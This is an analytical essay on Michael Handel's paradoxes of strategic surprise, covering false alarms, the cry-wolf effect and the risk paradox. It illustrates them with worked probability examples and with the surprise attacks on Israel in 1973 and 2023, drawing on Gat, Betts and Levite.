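# Michael Handel's paradoxes of strategic surprise and why warnings fail

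## What strategic surprise is and why Handel thought more warning could mean less

Strategic surprise is an attack, or another major move by an opponent, that catches its victim unprepared because it contradicts what the victim expected. Scholars return most often to Japan's raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the German invasion of the Soviet Union the same year, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. After such disasters, governments tend to ask for more intelligence and more sensitive warning systems. Michael I. Handel, a scholar of strategy who died in 2001, argued through a set of paradoxes that these remedies create new ways to be surprised, so a state can have good information, work hard at warning and still miss the attack.

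Handel came to the subject through the 1973 war, which he wrote about in *Perception, Deception and Surprise* (1976). *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) presented a general theory of warning before turning to the same case. He returned to the argument in "Intelligence and the Problem of Strategic Surprise" (1984), which Betts and Mahnken made the opening chapter of their memorial volume for him, *Paradoxes of Strategic Intelligence*. He taught at the US Army War College from 1983 and at the Naval War College from 1990, and the Clausewitz Homepage lists him as the founder and US editor of *Intelligence and National Security*, an early journal in a new field. In *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz (2024) suspects that most readers now know him for his books on Clausewitz and Sun Tzu. Wirtz, whom Handel helped as a graduate student, adds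 that Handel never wrote a theory of surprise as such, though he had found most of the parts for one.

### What surprise gives the attacker

Most surprise in war only makes a fight easier. Handel described the advantage in roughly those terms in 1984. The side with fewer troops can gather superior forces at a time and place of its choosing, against a defender who is off balance. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, thinks this understates the advantage. When surprise is complete, there is no fight for a while because nobody is resisting, and the attacker only has to solve problems of logistics, such as how fast a column can drive down an unblocked road.

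The effect of surprise wears off quickly. At Pearl Harbor, the first wave of Japanese aircraft apparently suffered few casualties. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, Japan had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had damaged the island's defences. A few hours' warning can therefore be very valuable if the defender acts on it.

### Warning, signals and noise

A warning is a judgement, passed to someone who can act on it, that an attack may be coming. Private suspicions and unread reports do not count. If no attack follows, the warning was a false alarm, even if the enemy planned an attack and called it off. Intelligence services have traditionally classified warnings as ambiguous or unambiguous. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that this distinction gives policymakers a false sense of security because it encourages them to plan around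 a certainty that may never arrive.

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor gave the field its terms for explaining why certainty is scarce. A signal is information that truly points to the coming event. Noise is irrelevant, ambiguous or misleading information that hides the signals. According to Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2025), Wohlstetter blamed both a lack of concrete warnings and a failure to tell signals from noise. Later studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 war found that the victims had held reliable warning intelligence, and researchers shifted their attention from what victims knew to how they interpreted it.

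Wohlstetter's terms "signal" and "noise" are much easier to apply after the event. A report that an army has moved three divisions towards a border turns out to be a signal if the army then attacks, and noise if it was holding an exercise.

In the 1977 article, Handel sorted noise by source. Some comes from the enemy, who keeps secrets, spreads false stories and may not have decided what to do. Some comes from the international environment, where a crisis elsewhere distracts analysts and a long calm makes them less curious. The victim generates the rest through its own politics, routines and settled beliefs about what the enemy would or would not do. The remedy depends on the source, because better spying may get past the enemy's secrecy but does not correct an analyst's fixed beliefs.

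Noor and Payró (2026) model the noise an enemy adds in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, where a predator creeps towards its prey under the ordinary sounds of a forest. When the forest is safe, each moment's noise is independent of the last. An approaching predator adds noise of its own, and the prey has to decide from the sequence whether to stay vigilant. The prey can't tell from a single sound, but a streak of noise suggests a predator, because noise during an approach becomes more and more likely to continue once it has started. This is mildly encouraging for analysts, because reports that are useless one by one may still be informative in order. But the prey in the model knows what a safe forest sounds like and how a predator would behave, while an intelligence service has only a handful of past attacks to learn from, most of them on other countries.

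### Intentions and capabilities

Analysts can assess an enemy's capabilities or its intentions. Capabilities are easier to assess because tanks and bridging equipment are hard to hide and can be counted. Intentions may be known to only a few people and can change overnight. If analysts judge by capabilities alone, a country facing a large army across its border will be on alert more or less permanently, because that army can always attack. Judging by intentions lets the country stand down most of the time, but its safety then depends on a single guess about what the enemy plans to do.

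Handel wanted more attention paid to intentions because a state may start a war for political gain without expecting to win on the battlefield, in which case its decision need not follow from the balance of forces. He also warned analysts against projecting their own side's military doctrine onto the enemy. Wirtz gives an example of how hard it is to judge an enemy's intentions. In September 1962, a CIA estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba, because doing so would be too risky. The estimate was a sensible reading of Soviet interests, and some of Nikita Khrushchev's own advisers were warning him of the same risk, but he went ahead with the deployment.

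### Collecting more adds noise as well as signals

The abstract of the 1977 article lists five "intelligence paradoxes (or contradictions)", three in the theoretical part and two in the study of the Yom Kippur War. Handel's writings as a whole contain more, including two that concern the attacker's side. In the risk paradox, a very risky attack becomes safer because it looks too unlikely to guard against. In the self-negating prophecy, a warning prompts the precautions that stop the attack. The others concern information and alarms. "Contradiction" is a strong word for them, since it implies that a remedy defeats itself whatever anyone does, whereas a trade-off implies that the remedy works but has drawbacks, and that someone can choose how far to apply it.

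The first lesson Handel drew in 1977 was that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise. Attacks are rare, so most of what any new source delivers will have nothing to do with one. Someone also has to read each report before the attack starts. If collection doubles and the number of analysts stays the same, the new signals arrive with a lot of new noise, and some of the old signals wait longer to be read.

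More reports can give analysts useful information, but they also take up limited attention. An analyst with unlimited time could set the useless reports aside and be no worse off, so the harm comes from a shortage of attention, which a service can spend money to reduce. Handel's advice involves the same trade-off. He also urged services to pass information more freely up and down the hierarchy, which helps people who lacked it but gives everyone more to read.

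In *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (2025), Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, observes that services collect information on what they already expect, and that what they collect then strengthens the expectation. If so, the growing file is a biased sample, and extra readers would not fix that. A service that believes the threat lies in the north will build up excellent files on the north, and their size will look like evidence that most of the activity is there.

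### A more sensitive system gives more false alarms

Any warning system needs a threshold, a level of suspicious activity above which it raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches attacks that would otherwise be missed. It also causes more false alarms over exercises, bluffs and misread messages, because near the threshold these look the same as attacks.

How much harm false alarms do depends on the base rate, meaning how often attacks happen. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the warning system is fairly accurate. As an invented example, suppose attacks come in 1 week out of 500, and a system raises the alarm in 90% of the weeks when an attack is coming and in 5% of quiet weeks. Over 500 weeks, a little under ten years, it will on average give 0.9 correct alarms and about 25 false ones (5% of 499). The chance that any given alarm is right is 0.9 divided by 25.85,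 or about 3.5%.

The government, worried about the 10% of attacks the system misses, lowers the threshold for a warning. The system now catches 98% of attacks but also gives a false alarm in 15% of quiet weeks.

| Average over 500 weeks | Original system | More sensitive system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| False alarms | 24.95 | 74.85 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 3.5% | 1.3% |
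| Weeks between alarms | about 19 | about 7 |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it (1 to 499 here) multiplied by the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 90/5, or 18, for the original system and 98/15, or about 6.5, for the sensitive one. Both alarms are informative, but the starting odds are so low that even multiplying them by 18 leaves an attack unlikely, and the change of threshold reduces that ratio by nearly two thirds. Each additional attack that the new system catches brings more than 600 additional false alarms.

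None of this is contradictory. The sensitive system does miss fewer attacks, and a country that can tolerate 75 false alarms a decade may reasonably prefer it. The trade-off holds only while the evidence stays the same. A new source that better distinguishes attacks from exercises can help the system catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. Handel allowed for this, and wanted services to develop elaborate criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as whether several enemy countries are mobilising at once and what their foreign advisers are doing.

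### More alerts mean less with each one

The example so far assumes that commanders act on every alarm. Suppose instead that after years of false alarms they act on only half, chosen more or less at random. With the sensitive system, they are then ready for 49% of attacks (half of 98%), compared with 90% when they acted on every alarm from the original system. They also mobilise more often, about 38 times in 500 weeks compared with 26.

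This case comes closest to a contradiction, because an attempt to reduce the risk of surprise has increased it. That happens only if commanders become sufficiently less responsive to alarms. If they always acted on the original system's alarms, the more sensitive system still reduces the risk as long as they act on more than about 92% of its alarms. The tendency to ignore warnings after false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect, and measurements are needed to show whether it is anywhere near as strong as the example assumes.

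The slogan that each alert means less as alerts multiply also combines a statistical effect with a psychological one. Statistically, an alert means less if the added alerts are weaker than the old ones, as they are when someone lowers the threshold. If a new satellite produced twice as many alerts of the same quality, each would mean as much as before. Even then, people may tire of the number of alerts without keeping track of how good they are. Mistakes about timing add to the problem. Grabo, an American warning analyst, puts timing and the cry-wolf syndrome under one heading in the monograph *Warning Intelligence*. The two belong together because an analyst who is right about the plan but wrong about the date has raised a false alarm once that date passes.

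In 1977 Handel advised that in case of doubt it is "always safer to mobilize", even at very high cost, above all for a vulnerable state such as Israel. In the example, if mobilising in time would avert the whole loss from an attack, then acting on an alarm with a 3.5% chance of being right is worthwhile whenever that loss is more than about 29 times the cost of a mobilisation. For an alarm with a 1.3% chance, the figure is about 77. A small country facing invasion might well accept either ratio, so the fact that alarms are nearly always wrong is not enough reason by itself to ignore them. Handel told armies to take special care not to relax, but he could not offer a way to keep people alert through all those mobilisations.

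Governments can partly avoid this problem by grading alarms by strength instead of treating each one as a yes or a no. When a government lowers its threshold, it still gets the strong alarms that the old system would have given, mixed with weaker ones. Commanders who can tell them apart could keep acting on the strong ones and lose nothing. The 49% figure assumes that commanders discard alarms at random, which they have to do only if every alarm looks the same to them. Ikani (2025) makes a related argument in *Beyond the Binary* that the success of warnings, judged afterwards, lies on a spectrum from none to complete.

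### Quiet can hide preparations

Handel also thought that calm could act as noise. In a quiet period, observers get used to routine, and an enemy who moves slowly can fit his preparations into it. The absence of alarming reports then reassures people when it should not. This conflicts with what Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, called a widely held belief that evidence of an attack will grow and improve as the attack approaches, so that the clearest warning comes in the last days or hours. Someone who believes this will take having little evidence as a sign that there is still time.

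Taken literally, the paradox is nonsense. If activity on the border makes an attack more likely, quiet must make it less likely, and an analyst who finds both alarming is no longer using evidence. In the example, the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 500, and it falls to about 1 in 4,700 when the original system raises no alarm. But every attack the system misses comes in a week when it was silent, so historians who study surprise attacks will find calm before them. They seldom have reason to write about the hundreds of calm weeks that weren't followed by an attack.

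A narrower point still holds. The 1 in 4,700 figure depends on the system missing a tenth of attacks regardless of what the enemy does. An enemy who has learned what sets off the alarm can avoid doing it, and the absence of an alarm is then weaker evidence that no attack is coming than the system's past record suggests.

### A trusted source gets too few questions

The last of these paradoxes concerns reputation. When an agency has been right for years, people trust it and stop checking its work, so its next mistake goes unchallenged. People also come to rely too much on a single secret source once it has proved its worth. Wirtz, drawing on Ephraim Kam's 1988 book *Surprise Attack*, calls this the "Ultra syndrome", after the intelligence Britain gained from reading German ciphers in the Second World War.

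Trusting a good record is normally sensible, and checking takes time, so this too is a trade-off. But in the example, an agency that did no work and reported "no attack" every week would be right 99.8% of the time. It would have a superb reputation, which would be no guide to how it performs in the one week when an attack comes.

Handel's remedy was competition among several intelligence agencies, differing opinions inside each of them, and devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Whether this brings back the false alarms depends on how many agencies must agree before the alarm sounds. Suppose the country has three agencies, each as good as the original system, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can raise the alarm, false alarms come in about 14% of quiet weeks, which is almost as bad as the sensitive system. If at least two must agree, the country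 catches 97% of attacks, with false alarms in under 1% of quiet weeks. About one alarm in five is then right, compared with one in 29 before.

That argument depends on the assumption of independence. Agencies in one country read many of the same reports, and their analysts may well share an idea of what the enemy would never dare to do. If they do, they will tend to miss the same attack, and their agreement will make the mistake more convincing.

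## What two surprise attacks show: October 1973 and October 2023

In 1973 Israel relied on military intelligence alone for its national intelligence estimate. The agency's head, Major General Eli Zeira, worked from what Israelis later called "the conception." The assumption was that Egypt would not attack until it could counter Israeli air power with aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

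The conception was reasonable and based on good sources, and for some years it was probably true. But during 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip of Sinai under cover of anti-aircraft missiles and hold it, in the hope of forcing negotiations. He didn't need long-range bombers for that, but Zeira's analysts missed the change and kept waiting for them.

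Israel's politicians had their own reasons for confidence. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) examines a July 1973 speech in which the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, spoke less about the military balance than about the superpowers' wish to avoid a war, American support for Israel and the weakness of Arab societies. Dayan also said that month that he expected no general war for ten years, according to *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996).

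### A promise of 48 hours

Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, so its defence depended on calling them up in time. Chorev, an Israeli colonel, writes that the army's plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning because Zeira had assured the general staff that he could provide it. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry after the war, found no grounds for such a guarantee. Nobody outside the intelligence services had the knowledge to check it, and whether it could be kept depended largely on decisions in Cairo. Sadat told his war minister the date of the attack only four days beforehand.

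Handel concluded in 1977 that armies should base their plans on having no warning time. A small country that did this would have to keep far more people in uniform or accept losing ground at the start of a war. Israel had instead made its whole defence depend on the prediction that it would foresee an attack in time.

### The alert of spring 1973

There had already been false alarms. In late 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. In the consultations that followed, described in Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zeira put the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Within weeks, news came that Sadat had backed away.

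In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian who spied for the Mossad, was among the sources reporting that an attack was near. On 24 April Zeira told ministers of warnings of war within a month, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. Shalom notes that Zeira called an Egyptian attack in May very unlikely at the same meeting. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army anyway, in a redeployment known as Blue-White, but no attack came in May.

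According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him afterwards. *We Will be Two Ismails* describes the alert as costly, but the money probably mattered less than the authority Zeira gained.

Zeira had not earned that authority, because a warning can prevent the attack it predicts, which Handel calls a self-negating prophecy. If no attack follows a mobilisation, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or the mobilisation deterred the enemy.

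Suppose Elazar had thought in April that there was a 50% chance of a real Egyptian plan. If mobilising always deters a planned attack, there will be no attack whether or not Egypt had a plan, so his estimate in June should still be 50%. If mobilising deters only half of planned attacks, the odds that there was a plan fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and his estimate should fall to 33%. He would have learned much more from a quiet May if Israel had not mobilised, but no general would leave a border undefended to test his intelligence chief's judgment.

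Later evidence suggests that the alert did not deter Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. It also draws on Egyptian memoirs to argue that Egypt was not about to attack. QOSHE, by contrast, reports that Sadat intended to fight in May but postponed the war because the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. According to *We Will be Two Ismails*, Egypt and Syria had already chosen October, though Henry Kissinger took credit for a delay.

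These accounts differ on what Sadat intended, and he may have changed his mind more than once. But none of them gives the Israeli alert as the reason he held back, so the alert is probably a poor example of a self-negating prophecy, though it is the usual one. Israel's leaders did not have this evidence in October, and Zeira's reputation depended on what they knew then.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* also suggests that Israeli leaders questioned the conception before the war. Libyan Mirage jets and Iraqi Hunters reached Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for an Egyptian attack. The general staff revised its plans, and the government told the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer. If this account is right, the false alarm did some good, and the question is why Israeli intelligence returned to a belief that events had already undermined.

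### Deception by routine

Handel wrote in "Intelligence and Deception" (1982) that deception takes few resources and is very likely to work. He doubted that being on guard against it helped much, since an analyst who suspects a trick may dismiss a true report as planted. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology to reach a similar view. He found that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes, because people interpret conflicting facts to fit their existing beliefs.

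Egypt hardly had to lie about its preparations, because its army held large exercises by the canal almost every year. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* recounts that each one made Israelis fear an invasion that did not come. In late September 1973 Cairo announced another exercise for 1 to 7 October. Convoys arrived every night, and the noise of tractors kept Israeli soldiers on the canal awake. Israeli observers had learned from the earlier exercises, all of them harmless, that such activity was not a threat.

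Israel had already heard a report that a war might grow out of a large Egyptian exercise. Marwan and the head of the Mossad discussed that report when they met on the night before the war, and Marwan said that this was now happening. Knowing about the trick in advance had not helped Israel, which supports Handel's doubts about being on guard.

It is harder to say how much the deception added. Israeli officers told the Americans that the Egyptian deployment was defensive, and they gave a similar answer about Syria, although the announced exercise was Egyptian. So they might well have explained away the Egyptian build-up without any cover story. The high success rates that scholars report for deception are also open to doubt, because historians may never learn of tricks that had no effect.

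### The first days of October

King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel on 25 September 1973 to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. QOSHE counts 11 further war warnings that Israel received from foreign intelligence sources that month. In early October the Egyptian and Syrian armies moved into emergency deployments on the borders, and Soviet advisers and their families then began leaving Syria.

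American agencies saw much of this too. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, quotes an official postmortem that described the intelligence as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. But on 3 October the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged the Syrian and Egyptian moves "coincidental", according to a US Department of Defense history. The agreement between American and Israeli assessments was weak confirmation, because the Americans had relied on Israeli estimates. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said during the war that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

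On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence circulated a review that listed many signs of an attack. It nevertheless concluded, in paragraph 40, that the probability of war was low because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed.

Elazar did not fully accept this. According to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, but did not call up the reserves. His deputy, Israel Tal, had pressed him to call them up. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* reports Tal's argument that a needless call-up would waste money and spoil people's holidays, whereas failing to make a necessary one would mean disaster. Handel's advice to mobilise when in doubt rests on the same reasoning.

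Tal's argument persuades only someone who expects a disaster. Elazar and Dayan thought the regular army could hold the line until the reservists arrived, so they saw little risk in waiting. INSS rightly considers this a separate mistake from the low estimate of the chance of war, because a more cautious view of the regular army would have justified calling up the reserves even if war was unlikely.

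At 16:45 that day, military intelligence received a message explaining the Soviet departures. The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe* describes it as a warning of the coming war that came just over 21 hours before the attack.

### Ten hours instead of 48

Marwan's warning finally moved the government. At 03:50 on 6 October, which was Yom Kippur, Meir's military secretary woke her with the news from London. The full telegram, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, said that Egypt and Syria would attack that day "towards evening". Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. When asked about the logic of starting a war then, he replied that it made no sense.

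Marwan also thought Israel might stop the attack by broadcasting that it knew the plan, and the head of the Mossad proposed doing so through news agencies. This would have been a deliberate self-negating prophecy. Meir did tell the American ambassador that morning that Egypt and Syria should know Israel was aware of their plans, but only a few hours were left before the attack.

At 08:05 Meir's advisers were still arguing over how many reservists to mobilise. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that Elazar wanted a large call-up and Dayan a partial one, and that Meir sided with Elazar. She rejected a pre-emptive air strike because she feared losing American support. The ministers expected the attack at 18:00, a time Marwan had not given. The sirens sounded at about 14:00, during a cabinet meeting. Israel had received roughly ten hours' warning. It lost about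 2,656 soldiers in the war (Israel State Archives, 2023).

Even this nearly certain warning left room for error about the hour and disagreement about the response. Copple uses 1973 to argue against planning around unambiguous warning, and the events of the last morning support that argument.

### Why a reckless plan can be a safer one

Marwan's remark that the war made no sense illustrates Handel's risk paradox. Handel wrote that the greater the risk of an attack, "the less likely it seems, and the less risky it becomes".

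"Risk" here covers both the chance of failure and the damage that failure would do. Suppose an attacker would lose 10 units in a modest raid if the defender were alert, and the defender is alert half the time. The expected loss is 5. A reckless attack would lose 50 against an alert defender, but it seems so absurd that the defender is alert to it only 5% of the time, so the expected loss is 2.5. If the defender were alert 20% of the time, the expected loss would be 10, and the reckless attack would be riskier than the raid. The paradox holds only when the chance that the defender is alert falls by a larger factor than the potential loss rises, and Handel gave no reason why it always should.

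Wirtz thinks Handel also left out how the victim contributes to the result, and he tries to explain this in his own theory. The weaker side is drawn to surprise because it cannot get what it wants against an alert opponent. The stronger side judges the same plan by assuming its own forces will be alert and fighting, and on that assumption the plan is foolish. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that the communists hoped to start an uprising in South Vietnam. They correctly judged that the population would not rise, so they discounted an attack that came anyway.

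The theory predicts that a weaker attacker will do badly once surprise wears off, because the other side is still stronger. So surprise reduces the risk of losing the first day much more than the risk of losing the war. Egypt in 1973 fits this prediction only partly. Sadat was the weaker party, and Israel judged him by the balance of forces, but his plan was limited to a strip about 10 kilometres deep. That was much less reckless than the larger war Israeli analysts thought he would have to fight.

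### 7 October 2023

The Hamas attack from Gaza, fifty years and a day later, is a better test because the plan was extremely ambitious. Hamas meant to take and hold territory between Gaza and the West Bank, which it could not have done against an alert Israeli army. Its fighters got about halfway to the West Bank, killed around 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

Wirtz, writing in spring 2024, collects reports that Israeli intelligence had held a copy of the invasion plan, codenamed "Jericho Wall", for at least a year. The military dismissed it as aspirational, a description of what Hamas would like to do rather than what it could do. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan. Intelligence officers with the border units received the warning, but they too doubted that Hamas could do this. Soldiers who monitored the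 border reported that Hamas was studying the fortifications and rehearsing how to breach them. Their reports reached senior officers with the activity described as ordinary.

Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence still thought Hamas could break through the barrier in a few places at most, but it broke through in about 30. The army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack, and the units on the border were at half strength for the holiday. Wirtz quotes the former national security adviser Yaakov Amidror as saying that "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible".

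This is good evidence for Wirtz's account of the stronger side. Officials mostly accepted that the plan and the training were real. They asked how far Hamas would get against the Israeli army, but they should also have considered an attack with nobody there to stop it.

But officials were also calm because they thought Hamas did not want a war. Hamas encouraged this belief by talking on compromised phone systems about avoiding hostilities, while planning the attack through couriers and secure landlines. In its inquiry, published in February 2025, the Israeli army attributed much of the failure to this belief. It had for years considered Hamas deterred and uninterested in a full-scale war. The army also put the number of attackers at more than 5,000, compared with about 4,000 in Wirtz's account. The mistake about what Hamas wanted is closer to the conception of 1973 than to the risk paradox,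 and it could have led to the same surprise even if the plan had looked feasible.

### Bar-Joseph's case against Zeira

Handel's 1977 article presented the surprise of 1973 as inevitable, given how Israeli decision-makers saw their situation. Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar who has spent much of his career on the 1973 failure, thinks it was avoidable and blames particular officers, Zeira above all. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in military intelligence's research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who read paragraph 40 did not know that.

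Bar-Joseph's more serious charge is that Zeira misled his superiors. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt that were supposed to give a last warning. Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira had left the devices off but let Elazar and Dayan believe the devices were on and had picked up nothing. He also blames Zeira for holding back the message about the Soviet departures until the next morning.

The five analysts weaken Handel's claim that surprise is inevitable. They had the same sort of minds as Zeira and worked in the same institution, yet they read the evidence correctly. The surprise was therefore inevitable only if their view was bound to be lost before it reached the people who could act on it, and a more candid intelligence chief could surely have passed it on.

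It is less clear how much that would have changed. If Elazar had seen the Soviet message at once and mobilised, he would have had about 21 hours instead of ten, still less than half of what his plans assumed. Dayan had his own reasons to doubt that war was coming, and he resisted a full call-up even after Marwan's warning. Zeira's scepticism had looked right in December 1972 and again in May 1973. A fair judgement of the five analysts depends on what they had said on those occasions, because people who had expected war each time would have been right in October without being much better at telling a real attack from a false alarm.

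The October 2023 attack is some evidence against explaining the 1973 failure by one man's character. The Agranat Commission had recommended ending military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates and encouraging more critical thinking, yet decades later different officers still explained away accurate reports. Bar-Joseph's defenders could reply that an analyst also gave a correct warning in 2023 and identifiable people dismissed it.

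A single case can show that a particular surprise was avoidable, if a realistic decision would have prevented it, but not how often such decisions get made. Suppose Handel's view implies that surprise succeeds 95% of the time and Bar-Joseph's implies 60%. If one attempt were drawn at random and had succeeded, it would favour Handel's view by a factor of only about 1.6. Scholars study the 1973 and 2023 attacks because the surprise worked, so these successes are not evidence of how often surprise succeeds. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, claims that attackers achieved surprise every time they tried for it in the 20th century. Testing that claim requires a list of attempts that includes any failures.

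## What comparisons of many attacks and studies of false alarms show

Gat counted only attempts at surprise at the start of a war, and found 13 in the 20th century. They run from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and include Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Israel's attacks on Egypt in 1956 and 1967, and the 1973 war. All 13 caught the defender unprepared. Gat insists that these are all the attempts there were, not a selection of successful ones.

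If he is right, surprise is probably not easy to avoid. With a 60% chance of success each time, 13 successes in a row would happen in about one of every 770 series of that length. With a 95% chance, they would happen about half the time. But 13 is a small number, and even with an 80% chance they would happen about one time in 18.

Attackers on land can seldom hide their preparations, but Gat argues that defenders who saw the troops did not expect an attack because a build-up can usually be explained innocently. In 1990 American satellites could see the Iraqi army gathering near Kuwait, but American and Kuwaiti officials thought Iraq was bluffing to win a disputed oil field. Stalin thought the German troops on his border were there partly to put pressure on him and partly because Germany feared a Soviet attack. Such explanations are often correct, because many build-ups end without war. Zeira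 later compared the problem to choosing between a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue one that predicts peace and is right for thousands of days running.

Gat also argues that the biases and personalities of particular officials can't explain a result that never varies. This is a fair objection to blaming Zeira alone for the surprise in 1973, but a bias that all defenders share could produce the same result every time.

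### Attacks that never happened

One objection to Gat's count is that it may omit failed attempts. He replies that historians know the wars of the 20th century too well to have overlooked any. But if an attacker sees the victim mobilise and calls off the attack, there may be no war for historians to study. Gat's list does not include the attack that Sadat reportedly ordered for December 1972 and then dropped.

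Suppose states plan 40 surprise attacks in a century, and in 20 cases the victim finds out and visibly mobilises, and the attacker backs down. Historians will find only the other 20 attacks, all of them surprises. They might conclude that warning never works, even though it worked in half the cases.

Gat considers that attackers may wait for a better moment, but finds it "mind-boggling" that every decision to go ahead succeeded. This success is much less remarkable if attackers go ahead only when they can see that the victim is unprepared. His count would then mainly measure how well attackers can judge the other side's readiness.

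Nobody knows how many planned attacks a visible defence has stopped. The US Army War College's War Room, introducing an interview with the political scientist Richard Betts, says that far more attacks are thwarted than succeed, but gives no count. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replies to Gat with some examples of good warning. The Mossad predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil. American and British intelligence warned Ukraine of the 2022 Russian invasion and its date. Neither case refutes Gat, because the Shah's fall was not an attack and the invasion of Ukraine was in the 21st century. Gat himself calls Ukraine an exception.

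A yes-or-no count also leaves out how much a late or partial warning can achieve. The 1973 war counts as a success for the attackers, although Israel had about ten hours' warning and had already raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Gat, who denies that surprise is nearly inevitable, says in his response to Barnea that the Golan would have fallen without the extra tanks, Marwan's warning and the call-up of reserves on the morning of the attack.

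### Betts on why remedies disappoint

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because their causes are mostly dilemmas rather than repairable faults. He held that the major failures come mainly from leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so reorganising the agencies would leave most of the problem unsolved. He argued that the other usual remedies either require more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

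One such remedy is to have advisers argue rival positions in front of a leader. Betts pointed out that if the advisers are equally skilled and well informed, the debate will strengthen wrong arguments as well as right ones. A leader who is not an expert then has to choose between experts who disagree. More written analysis also has a drawback, because officials may not have time to read it. Even during his brief time in a junior post on the US National Security Council staff, Betts never had time to read everything relevant to his work.

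He also compared the reforms that Israelis proposed after the 1973 war with American institutions. The proposals included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit for evaluating intelligence. The United States had, or had recently had, a counterpart to each, yet it also failed to foresee the war. But American analysts had relied on Israeli estimates, which weakens the comparison, since a country with the same institutions and its own sources might have done better.

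Betts makes a good case that every warning system will sometimes fail. He quotes a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. No reform is likely to produce an analyst who beats that record without raising some false alarms. But a remedy that creates new problems may still do more good than harm, and the only way to find out is to compare warnings that failed with warnings that worked.

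### Pearl Harbor and Midway

In his 1987 book *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises*, Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii learned to read part of Japan's naval communications and concluded that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway. American planes sank four Japanese aircraft carriers, and the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* calls the codebreaking instrumental in the victory. Levite concluded that good enough information can prevent surprise.

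The warnings before Pearl Harbor were much vaguer. Copple recounts that on 27 November 1941 the US Navy warned of a Japanese move "in any direction", while its analysts in Hawaii expected an assault on Malaya. A year earlier, an admiral in Hawaii had written that Japan would probably strike first with an air attack on Pearl Harbor. He was right about the place, but a fleet cannot stay on full alert for a year in response to one memo.

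*Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (Betts 1989) replied to Levite. Betts's earlier emphasis on leaders points to a weakness in Levite's comparison, because the United States and Japan were already at war by June 1942. Admiral Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, needed to know where and when Japan would attack next, but he did not need persuading that it was willing to attack at all. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence failed to judge whether its enemies were willing to attack. Gat also finds that surprise attacks during a war sometimes fail, unlike those that begin one. Midway therefore shows that precise information can defeat surprise when leaders already expect to fight, but it is less clear that the same information would have been enough in peacetime.

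### Precise warnings and willing leaders

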